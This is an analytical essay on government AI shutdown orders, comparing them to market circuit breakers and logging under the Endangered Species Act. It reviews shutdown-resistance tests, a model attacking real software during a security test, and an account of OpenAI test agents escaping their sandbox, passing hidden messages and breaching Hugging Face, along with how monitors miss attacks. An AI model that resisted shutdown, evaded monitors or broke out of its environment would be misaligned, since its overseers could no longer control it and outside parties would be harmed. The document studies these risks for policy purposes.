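A magnet effect requires people to expect the halt, and almost nobody expected this one, except possibly insiders. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, and Anthropic's leaders knew from about 1 p.m. on 12 June that a shutdown was possible. There are no reports that anyone hurried work through the models that afternoon. Anthropic could check its records to see whether particular customers' use rose between about 1 p.m. and the shutdown.

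Even a customer tipped off about the shutdown would have had little work to rush through beforehand, because Fable 5 was three days old and was off for business customers in Copilot until an administrator enabled it. The research firm Forrester judged the direct losses to be limited for the same reason, according to *Quantitative Analysis*.

The order also left online the models that businesses relied on. In July, Opus 4.8 made up 28 percent of business spending on Anthropic's models, more than any other model, according to Ramp figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. It was also the fallback when Fable 5 went down. If the government had also stopped Opus 4.8, far more customers would have had to find another supplier that weekend.

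## Who might act early before an AI shutdown

A permanent shutdown law would make early action more likely than it was in June 2026, because everyone would know the power existed and some people would see an order coming. The table shows how the four conditions for a magnet effect apply to those who might act first.

| Party | Foresees the shutdown | Loses from it | Can act first | Brings it closer by acting |
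|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it cuts testing |
| Ordinary customer | Rarely | Yes, without a fallback | Only with a warning | Rarely |
| Criminal misusing the model | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsider who wants a shutdown | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, on purpose |
| AI agent | If it has clues | Depends on its goal | Yes, within seconds | If someone notices |

### Developers

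A developer's staff usually learn of trouble before officials do, so developers are the most likely to foresee a shutdown order. They couldn't escape one by releasing a model before the law took effect, because the emergency power in the U.S. House of Representatives bill would cover models already on the market. An early release could still earn some revenue before an order arrived, and officials might hesitate to stop a model that many customers already used. A magnet effect could arise if developers skipped safety tests to launch sooner, because that would make an incident, and therefore an order, more likely.

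Publishing a model's weights is the only kind of early release that a government can't reverse. The House bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider how developers distribute weights when updating the bill's definitions. Most developers would have little reason to publish their weights, because they would lose much of the income they were trying to protect by giving away their best model.

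A developer could instead arrange to fall outside the law. The bill applies only to systems that a company offers to outsiders, so a developer could keep its most capable model for its own staff and sell a weaker one. The revenue test might also leave a gap, since it counts what the company earned from the same technology in the previous calendar year. If the department treated each new model as a separate technology, a developer that replaced its models every year might never meet the test. That reading would defeat the purpose of the bill, and the Secretary could rule it out in the yearly update.

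A developer could most easily avoid trouble by not looking for incidents. It would have 15 days to report an incident, counted from when it "becomes aware" of it. Some incidents are obvious, such as one that kills ten people. Others, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor, may be found only if someone searches the records, so a developer that searched less would have less to report.

The House bill would partly offset this incentive. The Secretary could demand documents and testimony, and would have to consider a company's good faith when setting a fine. The bill also exempts structured testing, so developers could search hard for problems before release without having to report what they found. They would mainly be tempted to avoid looking after release, when real customers were using the system. A developer might also be tempted to describe an early release as a test to qualify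 for the exemption.

### Landowners who logged early

American landowners faced a similar choice under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, and economists have measured how they responded. The Act forbids owners to damage the habitat of an endangered species living on their land. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. Owners could legally cut pines that had no woodpeckers, but if the birds moved in, the owners could lose the right to log. Setting aside 200 acres for one colony cost an owner an estimated $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

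*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) explains when landowners gain by cutting timber early to avoid a restriction on logging. Suppose the timber will be worth 100 when it matures, cutting it early costs 10, and restricted land still earns 20 from uses such as selling pine straw. A restriction would then cost the owner 80. Cutting early is better if the chance of a restriction is above 12.5 percent, because 12.5 percent of 80 is 10. Owners with many woodpeckers nearby face a higher chance of restriction, so we would expect them to cut early more often.

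The two economists tested this on 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina, which the US Forest Service surveyed in the mid-1980s and again about five years later. They allowed for the age and value of the timber and the quality of the land. Owners with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1 percent chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand between the surveys. With 171 colonies, the average for the area with the most woodpeckers, the chance was 50.9 percent.

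Owners in that area also cut their trees about three years younger than owners with only a few colonies nearby. Lueck and Michael think this average probably reflects a few owners who cut decades early. They estimate that owners logged about 5,100 to 15,100 extra acres to avoid the rules. That land could have housed 25 to 76 colonies.

This is good evidence that people act early to avoid a rule, but the effect is modest and the estimate is rough. The link was statistically significant for colonies within 10 or 15 miles but not within 5, where one would expect it to be strongest. The economists suggest that some owners closest to the birds had already lost the right to log. The woodpeckers were concentrated in the Sandhills, and something else about that region could explain part of the difference. Still, Zhang also found in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* that owners near known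 or suspected habitat were more likely to cut their trees.

The study also doesn't show that the Act harmed woodpeckers overall. The Act stopped some owners who already had woodpeckers from logging, and Lueck and Michael couldn't tell whether it saved more habitat than it led owners to destroy.

The early cutting also seems to have faded. In a follow-up, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of it in data from the 1990s. By then the government had roughly halved the acreage it required for each colony and had begun to promise owners no further restrictions if they protected the birds they already had. In national forests in the Pacific Northwest, the Act reduced logging, presumably because the officials who ran them had nothing to gain by cutting early.

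People may rush to act when they learn that a rule is coming. In 1999 North Carolina proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report that, within a few months, landowners had developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as in a normal year. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes a similar response in Boiling Spring Lakes, where residents cut down mature pines after learning that officials were mapping woodpecker habitat.

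These landowners met the first three conditions for a magnet effect but not the fourth, because an owner who cuts the trees removes the risk of a restriction on that land. A developer that keeps its best model in-house would be in the same position.

The landowners' costs also suggest that developers would favor forms of evasion that cost them little. Commercial owners lost little by cutting early, because they would normally have cut their pines at 30 to 35 years anyway. A developer would lose far more by giving up $500 million in revenue to escape a shutdown law, but it would save money by searching less carefully for incidents. However, there are only a few frontier developers, and employees, customers and journalists watch them much more closely than anyone watches privately owned pines.

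### Customers

Most customers would hear of a shutdown order too late to rush work through, and rushing would seldom make an order more likely. Customers who did get a warning might run a week's work overnight, but they could also use the time to save files or move an essential task to another supplier.

Customers are more likely to respond long before a shutdown, by not building on a model at all, as Fei-Fei Li warned about SB 1047. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that Li also expected the shutdown requirement to disproportionately harm academic and public research. A university lab that can't afford to train its own model could lose a project if someone withdrew the model it relied on, unless the lab was running its own downloaded copy.

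Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, disagreed with Li's analysis. Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and argued that it left developers free to choose their own safety measures. In Kohler's account, Bengio was responding to the charge that the bill was heavy-handed and didn't address whether customers would avoid models that someone could switch off.

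Whether customers would stop using a model before a shutdown depends on how likely they think a shutdown is and how much it would cost them. Suppose a company would save $1 million a year by building on a frontier model, but a shutdown would cost it $5 million. The model is worth using if the chance of a shutdown is below 20 percent a year. If the company can spend $200,000 a year on a fallback that reduces the cost of a shutdown to $1 million, the model is worth using as long as the chance is below 80 percent. So most customers who could arrange a fallback would probably do so and keep using the model. That fits what happened after the June order, when many businesses decided they needed a fallback but few stopped paying Anthropic.

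### Criminals and hostile outsiders

Someone who uses a frontier model for crime can meet all four conditions. For example, a gang partway through a fraud may suspect that the developer has noticed, and it will lose its tool if the developer or the government cuts off access. It can respond by speeding up the fraud. The damage then comes sooner and may be greater, which makes a shutdown order more likely. The developer can often stop the gang by suspending its account, which needs no government order.

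Other outsiders might want the shutdown itself, because a rival company, a hostile government or an investor betting against the developer's shares could gain from it. Setting off a market-wide circuit breaker on purpose would take an enormous amount of selling, whereas an AI shutdown order depends on what a few officials believe.

In June the order came a day after Amazon's chief executive mentioned a jailbreak to White House officials. There is no sign that Amazon acted in bad faith, but the speed of the response shows how much influence one report can have. Three of the four kinds of incident in the House bill require no actual harm, so an outsider could allege one without pointing to any damage. Consulting two other officials would not help the Secretary if all three relied on the same misleading report.

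### Why an AI system might avoid shutdown

The AI system itself might act early. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called a system "corrigible" if it lets its programmers change it or turn it off, does not deceive them, and keeps its safety measures working. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews the arguments that such a system would be hard to build.

The main argument is that a system can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running. Suppose someone gives a system the sole goal of booking 50 hotel rooms. It then has a reason to avoid a shutdown after the 30th booking, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

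Thorstad replies that a system can have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Whether it resists shutdown then depends on how much weight each goal carries. Thorstad also criticises a mathematical argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that training puts no limits on how a system behaves in new situations. On that assumption, most goals a system might have learned would favour staying on. But today's models do apply what they learned in one situation to others. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

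Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 how uncertainty about what people want can remove an AI system's reason to resist shutdown. Suppose a system is considering an action that people would value at either +10 or −6, with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting a person who knows the true value decide is worth 5 on average, because that person will allow the good action and stop the bad one. The system therefore does best by letting the person keep control of the off switch.

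This reason to defer weakens if people make mistakes or the system is nearly certain. In the example, deferring stops being worthwhile if the person decides wrongly more than 37.5 percent of the time. If the system is 90 percent sure that the action is good, the limit falls to about 6 percent. The argument does not apply to a system that is indifferent to what people want.

Thorstad extends the argument to emergencies. An urgent request to stop is a sign that something may have gone badly wrong, so a system that cares about people should become more willing to shut down when it receives one.

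The philosopher Elliott Thornley's approach does not require the system to care about human wishes. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about how a system chooses, it will try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and try to cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen after a shutdown. Thornley therefore proposes training systems to have no preference about when they shut down. Such a system could prefer one course of events to another only if it shut down at the same time in both, so it would gain nothing by blocking its off switch.

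In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained simple agents in this way. The agents collected coins in a small grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. They learned to choose short and long games about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each. Thorstad objects that this indifference can make an agent give up large gains. If the short game offered one coin and the long game a hundred, the agent would still choose the short game about half the time.

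### A plan with five steps left

A system that can't prevent a shutdown may still rush to act before it. A coding agent, for example, might release an update immediately instead of testing it first. Suppose an agent can complete a plan worth 10 to its goal in five more steps, or take a cruder action worth 6 now. If the chance of a shutdown is 5 percent at each step, the agent has a 77 percent chance of finishing (0.95 to the fifth power), so waiting is worth 7.7. At 15 percent, waiting is worth only 4.4, less than acting now.

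| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of waiting | Value of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 | Wait |
| 5% | 7.7 | 6 | Wait |
| 10% | 5.9 | 6 | Act now |
| 15% | 4.4 | 6 | Act now |

The agent's choice changes when the chance of shutdown at each step is just under 10 percent. The choice also depends on how much work remains. With two steps left instead of five, waiting is worth 7.2 even at a 15 percent chance, so an agent has more reason to act early in the middle of a long task than near the end.

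The example assumes that a shutdown destroys the plan's entire value. If the agent had a 50 percent chance of resuming and finishing the work after a shutdown, waiting would be worth 7.2 at a 15 percent chance of shutdown and would again be the better choice. But even if the developer later restarts the model, its tasks may not resume.

One agent's haste could also spread to others. Suppose many copies of a model are working on similar tasks and each faces a 5 percent chance of shutdown per step, so all of them wait. If one copy takes the crude action anyway and alarms the people in charge, the chance might rise to 15 percent. Any copy that learned of this would do better to act immediately, which would cause more alarm. The same feedback occurs in markets, but agents could act within seconds, well before officials finished consulting.

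Thornley's proposal is meant to keep an agent from resisting shutdown, but it may not keep the agent from acting hastily. An agent with no preference about when it shuts down can still try to achieve as much as possible in whatever time it has. The crude action is better than the full plan only if the shutdown comes early, and the agent's lack of preference about timing doesn't determine whether it should prepare for an early shutdown or a late one.

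### How often models resist shutdown in tests

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran one of the most detailed tests of whether AI models avoid shutdown, using models released by 2025. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials when they were told to finish a task but not told to accept shutdown. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

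Google DeepMind researchers then eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Much of the original resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear or conflicting instructions. This is only partly reassuring, because instructions may also be unclear in a real emergency.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on three sets of software tasks. Partway through the work, the models received a request to stop, and they could check whether it came from the operator. The researchers counted a reply as resistance if the model delayed, refused or carried on working. Across all the models, the resistance rates for the three sets were 0.8, 1.4 and 3.6 percent.

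The table gives results for the set with the most resistance. It includes a version in which models couldn't check the request, and a separate test of whether they stopped for a false request they also couldn't check.

| Model | Resisted when able to check | Resisted when unable to check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
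| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Most models resisted less when they could check who was asking, so some of what looks like resistance is caution about impostors. That caution is useful because a hostile outsider could exploit a model that stops for false requests, without involving any government. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely resisted genuine requests, but it also stopped for most of the false ones. Checking did not always prevent resistance, and in the tasks drawn from real developers' work, 61 percent of the cases of resistance came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

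The rates of resistance also leave out replies in which the model neither stopped nor clearly carried on. On the tasks in the table, Qwen stopped in only 74 percent of cases and DeepSeek in 72 percent, even when they could check the request. Some of the unclear replies may just have been in the wrong format, but a person trying to stop an agent in an emergency would still have to deal with them.

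### Whether the tests measure haste

The figures from Schlatter's team measure only resistance. Biyani and colleagues come closer to measuring haste. When a model didn't stop, they classified its reply by the reason it gave, and one category covers models that took the request as a deadline and hurried. For example, after a warning that the computing budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

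Such replies were rare, about 15 out of more than 60,000 going by the published percentages. They made up 4.2 percent of the cases of resistance in one set of tasks and less than 1 percent in the other two. More models said that their task came first or that they had nearly finished, which is closer to reluctance to stop than to haste.

This is weak evidence about a rush before a shutdown, because the models had no warning until the request to stop arrived. They couldn't change their plans in advance, as the agent with five steps left does when it expects a shutdown later. Researchers could test for a rush by giving two groups of agents the same task, warning one group that a shutdown may be coming, and comparing how many checks each group skips. They would also need to record whether the agents stopped when told to, since an agent could rush its work and still obey.

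Biyani and colleagues point out that their test would also miss a model that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop, because such a model would appear fully obedient. They tested models only on software work and only with goals given in the instructions, so the results may not hold for a model that picked up a harmful goal during training.

Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. To see how obvious their tests were, the researchers asked two other AI models to judge whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. The two sets of standard tasks averaged above 0.94 out of 1 for looking like a test. The tasks drawn from real developers' work scored 0.79, about the same as the 0.81 average for transcripts from real use. The models under test may have noticed more or less than the judges did.

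*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think the situation is simulated. The researchers studied an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a British government security test. In reruns, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model might obey only when it suspects a test. Fable 5's perfect record in the first column of the table is therefore less informative than Qwen's 11.7 percent.

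## Deciding when to order a shutdown

Anyone can check whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent from the previous day's close, the first threshold for halting trading. No comparable number shows whether an AI model is dangerous, so an official would have to judge from incomplete evidence and might stop a safe model or leave a dangerous one running.

### What counts as an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists four kinds of incident that would permit a shutdown order.

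| Incident | Visible before serious harm? | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage | No | Whether the system caused the loss |
| Interference with a lawful instruction to shut down | Yes, once someone gives the instruction | Whether the system resisted or misunderstood |
| Concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism | Sometimes | Whether the system hid something or the monitor missed it |
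| Loss of control, meaning pursuit of a goal the developer or operator did not intend | Sometimes | What the system was trying to do |

Only the first criterion has numerical thresholds, so it looks the most like a circuit breaker, but it would take effect much later. Exchanges stop trading partway through a fall, whereas a shutdown ordered after the tenth death can only prevent further deaths. The damage would also take time to measure. If an agent corrupted the records of 500 companies at an average cost of $200,000 each, the total would reach $100 million, but the companies might need months to add up their losses.

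The other three could let the Secretary of Homeland Security act before anyone comes to harm, but they require a harder judgment. Suppose an agent keeps its notes in a folder that the monitor doesn't read. It may be hiding them, or it may have used the first folder it found, and the log would look the same either way. Investigators could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. But research by Anthropic and others has found that this is not always an accurate guide to a model's goals, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out.

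Engineers could check logs for some of the bill's examples of loss of control, such as a system changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission. But the bill lists these as examples of pursuing an unintended goal, so the Secretary might still have to establish what the goal was. For unauthorised access to the weights, the Secretary would not have to do this if the bill counted such access as an incident in itself.

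The Secretary must also determine that an incident "has occurred", and the bill sets no standard of proof for this. The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the clause on rules for graduated responses. A Secretary who had found no incident could not order a shutdown, even if they saw a 20 percent chance that a model would cause a disaster the next day.

### How likely the danger has to be

How sure an official should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, C the cost of a needless shutdown, and M the loss that a shutdown would avert, after subtracting the cost of the shutdown itself. Leaving the model running costs pM on average. Stopping it costs (1 − p)C, because the shutdown is needless only if the model is safe. Stopping is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

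p > C ÷ (C + M)

Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of damage and a shutdown would do 1 unit. Then C is 1, M is 99, and the official should stop the model if the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 percent.

An official who followed this rule perfectly would still order many needless shutdowns. If the chance of danger were 2 percent each time, 49 of every 50 orders would be needless, for a total loss of 49. The policy would still be worthwhile because the remaining order would avert a loss of 99. Critics who judged the official by the share of orders that proved necessary would wrongly conclude that the policy was a bad one.

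The threshold rises if a shutdown causes greater losses or prevents less damage. If hospitals and banks rely on the model and stopping it causes losses of 10, M falls to 90 and the threshold rises to 10 percent. If a shutdown causes losses of 1 but stolen copies would still do half the damage, M is 49 and the threshold is 2 percent. A milder step such as throttling usually causes smaller losses, so weaker evidence can justify it.

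The formula compares only two options, ordering a shutdown now or never ordering one. In practice, an official might wait an hour for better evidence, which makes sense if the model is unlikely to do much harm in that hour.

### Why most alarms would be false

When danger is rare, even a good alarm may not raise the chance of danger to the 1 percent threshold. Suppose a model is dangerous on one day in 10,000. An alarm goes off on 90 percent of the dangerous days and, wrongly, on 1 percent of the safe ones. Over a million days, it goes off on 90 of the 100 dangerous days and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe days. The chance of danger when it goes off is therefore 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9 percent, which is slightly too low to justify a shutdown.

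A second, independent check might detect 90 percent of real dangers and give a false alarm 10 percent of the time. It would confirm 81 of the first check's 90 real alarms and about 1,000 of its 9,999 false ones. The chance of danger when both signal it is 7.5 percent, well above the threshold. The second check gives false alarms far more often than the first, but it still helps because it is used only on the few days the first has flagged.

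| Policy over a million days | Needless shutdowns | Dangerous days missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shut down | 0 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Shut down on the first alarm | 9,999 | 10 | 10,989 |
| Shut down if both checks agree | 1,000 | 19 | 2,881 |

(The total counts 1 for each needless shutdown and 99 for each dangerous day missed.)

With these numbers, ordering a shutdown at the first alarm is worse than having no alarm. Waiting for the second check misses nine more dangerous days but avoids about 9,000 needless shutdowns.

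The result depends heavily on how common danger is, which nobody knows for any frontier model. If the model were dangerous on one day in 1,000, the first alarm alone would imply about an 8 percent chance of danger, and an immediate shutdown would be right. Two officials could therefore agree about the costs and the quality of the alarm but disagree about whether to act. Some evidence suggests that misbehaviour in testing is not very rare. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests.

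The two checks also have to fail for different reasons. If both rely on the same chain of thought, a model that left its plans out of it could get past both. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in every trial and missed 20 in every trial. Running the same monitor again would not help with those 20. The figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so current monitoring may do better. But to judge how likely danger is when an alarm goes off, an official needs to know the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate.

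### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's alarms went off weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym in an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet. They used the service that supplied their software packages to leave messages for one another and to get out of the environment. The table follows the account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

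| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not learn what the board meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents probing the network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | They rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
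| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detected the break-in | It removed the intruder and announced the attack on 16 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the attack | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the test |
| 20 July | The two companies compared stolen credentials and found a match | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

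The agents regained internet access on 8 July, 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test. They had posted their first message on the board 68 days before the alert.

Responders made an error of judgment on 27 June. They had traced the activity to the test and knew agents were using the package service to pass messages and move through the network. Pausing an internal test delays some research but cuts off no customers, and when C is that low, even a small chance of danger justifies a pause. The responders had some excuse, since a hacking test should produce activity that looks like hacking, and most of its alerts are presumably harmless. OpenAI still accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to a faster response.

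The alert on 19 July was also partly luck, because it concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have continued to see itself as a worried customer. Hugging Face might have found the link anyway, since its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts, but the company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was behind the attack. From 16 to 20 July, a Secretary with every power in the House bill could have known that AI agents had carried out a serious attack, but not which company to send an order to.

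Switching the model off also took time. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the main model's family, according to OpenAI's technical report. Six days later they shut down another version they had missed. A company could therefore tell the government in good faith that it had obeyed a shutdown order when it had not. The House bill would at least require the Secretary to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other technical checks.

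### The 30-minute rule

On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning, and pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the staff it pages can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In the formula's terms, the new rule sets a threshold close to zero. That suits an internal test, where a needless pause does little harm. The same rule would be much more harmful for a public model, where millions of users could lose access because staff needed an hour to understand an alert.

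Thirty minutes to notify staff and 30 more to investigate add up to an hour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents took roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days, an average of about 290 an hour. They could do real damage in an hour, but far less than in 11 days.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate probably overstates how much warning the monitors would give of the next incident, because OpenAI used this one to make them better at catching the same behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitors' designers had not seen.

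An early page also isn't enough by itself, since the alert of 27 June reached staff two weeks before the break-in. Under the new rule, a person or program would still have to rate such an alert as severe, and that judgment is easy to get wrong when the agents are supposed to be hacking something. The automated shutdown tools that OpenAI is building would also end a test if staff didn't answer a page quickly.

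### Would the House bill have covered the break-in?

The House bill probably would have covered the incident if it didn't exclude testing, but only under the trigger for loss of control. OpenAI's account describes stolen credentials and four downloaded code repositories, far short of ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It also doesn't describe agents resisting an instruction to shut down.

It is debatable whether the agents were hiding their messages. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service, they made a new message board by writing messages into folder names, which may have been the only method still open to them.

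Loss of control fits better, because the agents got round network restrictions and created administrator accounts without permission. One agent also wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged" from the original task into work for a "swarm". This weakens the argument OpenAI could make that the agents were trying to pass the test, as it had instructed, by a method it had not intended.

The exclusion for testing, which appears in the definitions of both an incident and loss of control, is a bigger obstacle. Even if a court held that the exclusion stops applying once a test reaches another company's servers, the bill covers only models offered to outsiders, and OpenAI had kept the main model in the attack for its own research. A smaller part of the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running on it copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI does not describe that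 model as internal-only, so a shutdown order might have applied to it more easily than to the model that did most of the damage.

The sponsors can't have written the exclusion with this case in mind. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) points out that their draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. They could narrow the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment. Developers could then still provoke bad behaviour in a sealed environment without having to report it.

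Even a bill that clearly covered the attack would probably not have stopped it. If the 15-day period for reporting an incident had started with the 27 June alert, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. If that period had started on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

An official may also have to decide how dangerous a model is in the hands of outsiders who get past its safeguards. After the US order of June 2026, which may have been a false alarm, Anthropic observed that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

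1. **Capability gain:** how much more the jailbreak lets someone do than existing tools, including weaker models.
2. **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

The first two criteria help an official estimate M, the loss that a shutdown would avert, and the last two help estimate p. Capability gain matters because a shutdown averts little if attackers can do the same thing with another model. But none of the four criteria measures C, the harm done by taking the model away from everyone else, so a high score can't settle whether to order a shutdown. The June proposal also didn't set a score at which a government should act.

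The scores can also conflict. One jailbreak might help an expert attack a power grid after weeks of work, while another lets anyone write a slightly more convincing scam email. The first scores high on capability gain and low on ease, and the second does the reverse. An official who added up the scores might rate the two jailbreaks as equally serious, although the first could do far more harm.

Anthropic has a stake in this scale, because its tests suggest that the jailbreak behind the June order would score low on capability gain. The criteria still seem reasonable, and Amazon, whose researchers found that jailbreak, is helping to draft the final version. The scale would not have helped in July, when OpenAI's agents caused the trouble without any outsider breaking their safeguards.

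Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on whether a danger must be confirmed before they act. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying fixes once it has confirmed the severity. OpenAI pauses an activity unless staff can show that the alert is false. Waiting for confirmation makes some sense for a public model, because a hasty fix could get in the way of ordinary customers. But an attack on a power grid would do so much damage that Anthropic should probably act before it is certain.

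For individual requests, Anthropic does act on weak evidence. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, since refusing one request usually does little harm. In an emergency, a refusal can do more harm. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. The staff had to use an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on their own computers.

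### Rules against discretion

Some market halts are automatic, and others have to be ordered. *Preparing for Market Disruption*, a memo the law firm Shearman & Sterling wrote when circuit breakers were triggered in March 2020, covers both the automatic rules and the discretionary powers to stop trading. Research on discretionary halts gives some reason to distrust whoever makes the decision.

*Why can't I trade?* (Marshall, Rogers and Zechman, 2018) examines how exchanges decided to halt trading in individual stocks between 2012 and 2015. Halts were less likely after good news than bad, and less likely for companies whose chief executives traded their company's shares opportunistically. The researchers concluded that the halts partly reflected the preferences of people the exchanges served. Halts that the researchers could not explain well also tended to come with smaller price moves and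 larger reversals afterwards, which they took as a sign that discretion made halts less effective. These findings do not prove favouritism, because the exchanges may have had good reasons not captured in the data.

The older studies covered in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, Subrahmanyam's review for the British government, had mixed results. One compared discretionary halts on the New York Stock Exchange with equally large price moves that had not led to a halt. After the halts, volatility was higher for a day and trading volume was higher for three days. The halts may not have caused these increases, since the exchange may have halted stocks when the news was more important. Officials closed the Tel Aviv market during the 1987 crash because sellers far outnumbered buyers. A study found that the closure smoothed price swings without changing how far prices eventually fell.

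None of this shows that automatic halts work better. In *Discussion of “Why Can't I Trade?”*, Drake (2023) found very little evidence that trading halts of any kind achieve what regulators hoped for, even though exchanges increasingly use them.

For AI, the choice is between company staff, a government official and an automatic trigger:

| | Company staff | Government official | Automatic trigger |
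|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About an hour under OpenAI's rule | Hours or days | Seconds |
| Likely error | Acting too late | Acting on poor information | False alarms, and dangers that nobody foresaw |
| Manipulation | Managers who want work to continue | Misleading reports and political pressure | Tampering with the monitor |
| Reluctance to act | High if the model earns money | Low after a scare, higher after a public mistake | None once someone has set it |

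A company may be too reluctant to order a shutdown because it loses all the revenue from a needless one but might suffer only part of the harm that its model does to others. Suppose again that C is 1 and M is 99, so the right threshold is 1 percent. If the company suffers a tenth of the harm, it would count damage of 10 instead of 100. Subtracting the shutdown cost of 1 makes M 9 for the company, so it would wait until the chance of danger was above 10 percent. It would keep the model running even when both checks in the earlier example agreed.

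An official might have the opposite bias. Suppose the public would blame the official for the whole disaster, but the official would feel only a tenth of the cost of a needless shutdown. The official's threshold would then be 0.1 percent, so the official would mistakenly order a shutdown on the first alarm. Giving the decision to the government could therefore prevent shutdowns from coming too late but make them too frequent.

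Companies do sometimes accept large costs. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused training for two weeks on models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But by then the break-in was public and OpenAI's reputation was at stake. Its staff had been less cautious in June, when only insiders knew about the warning signs.

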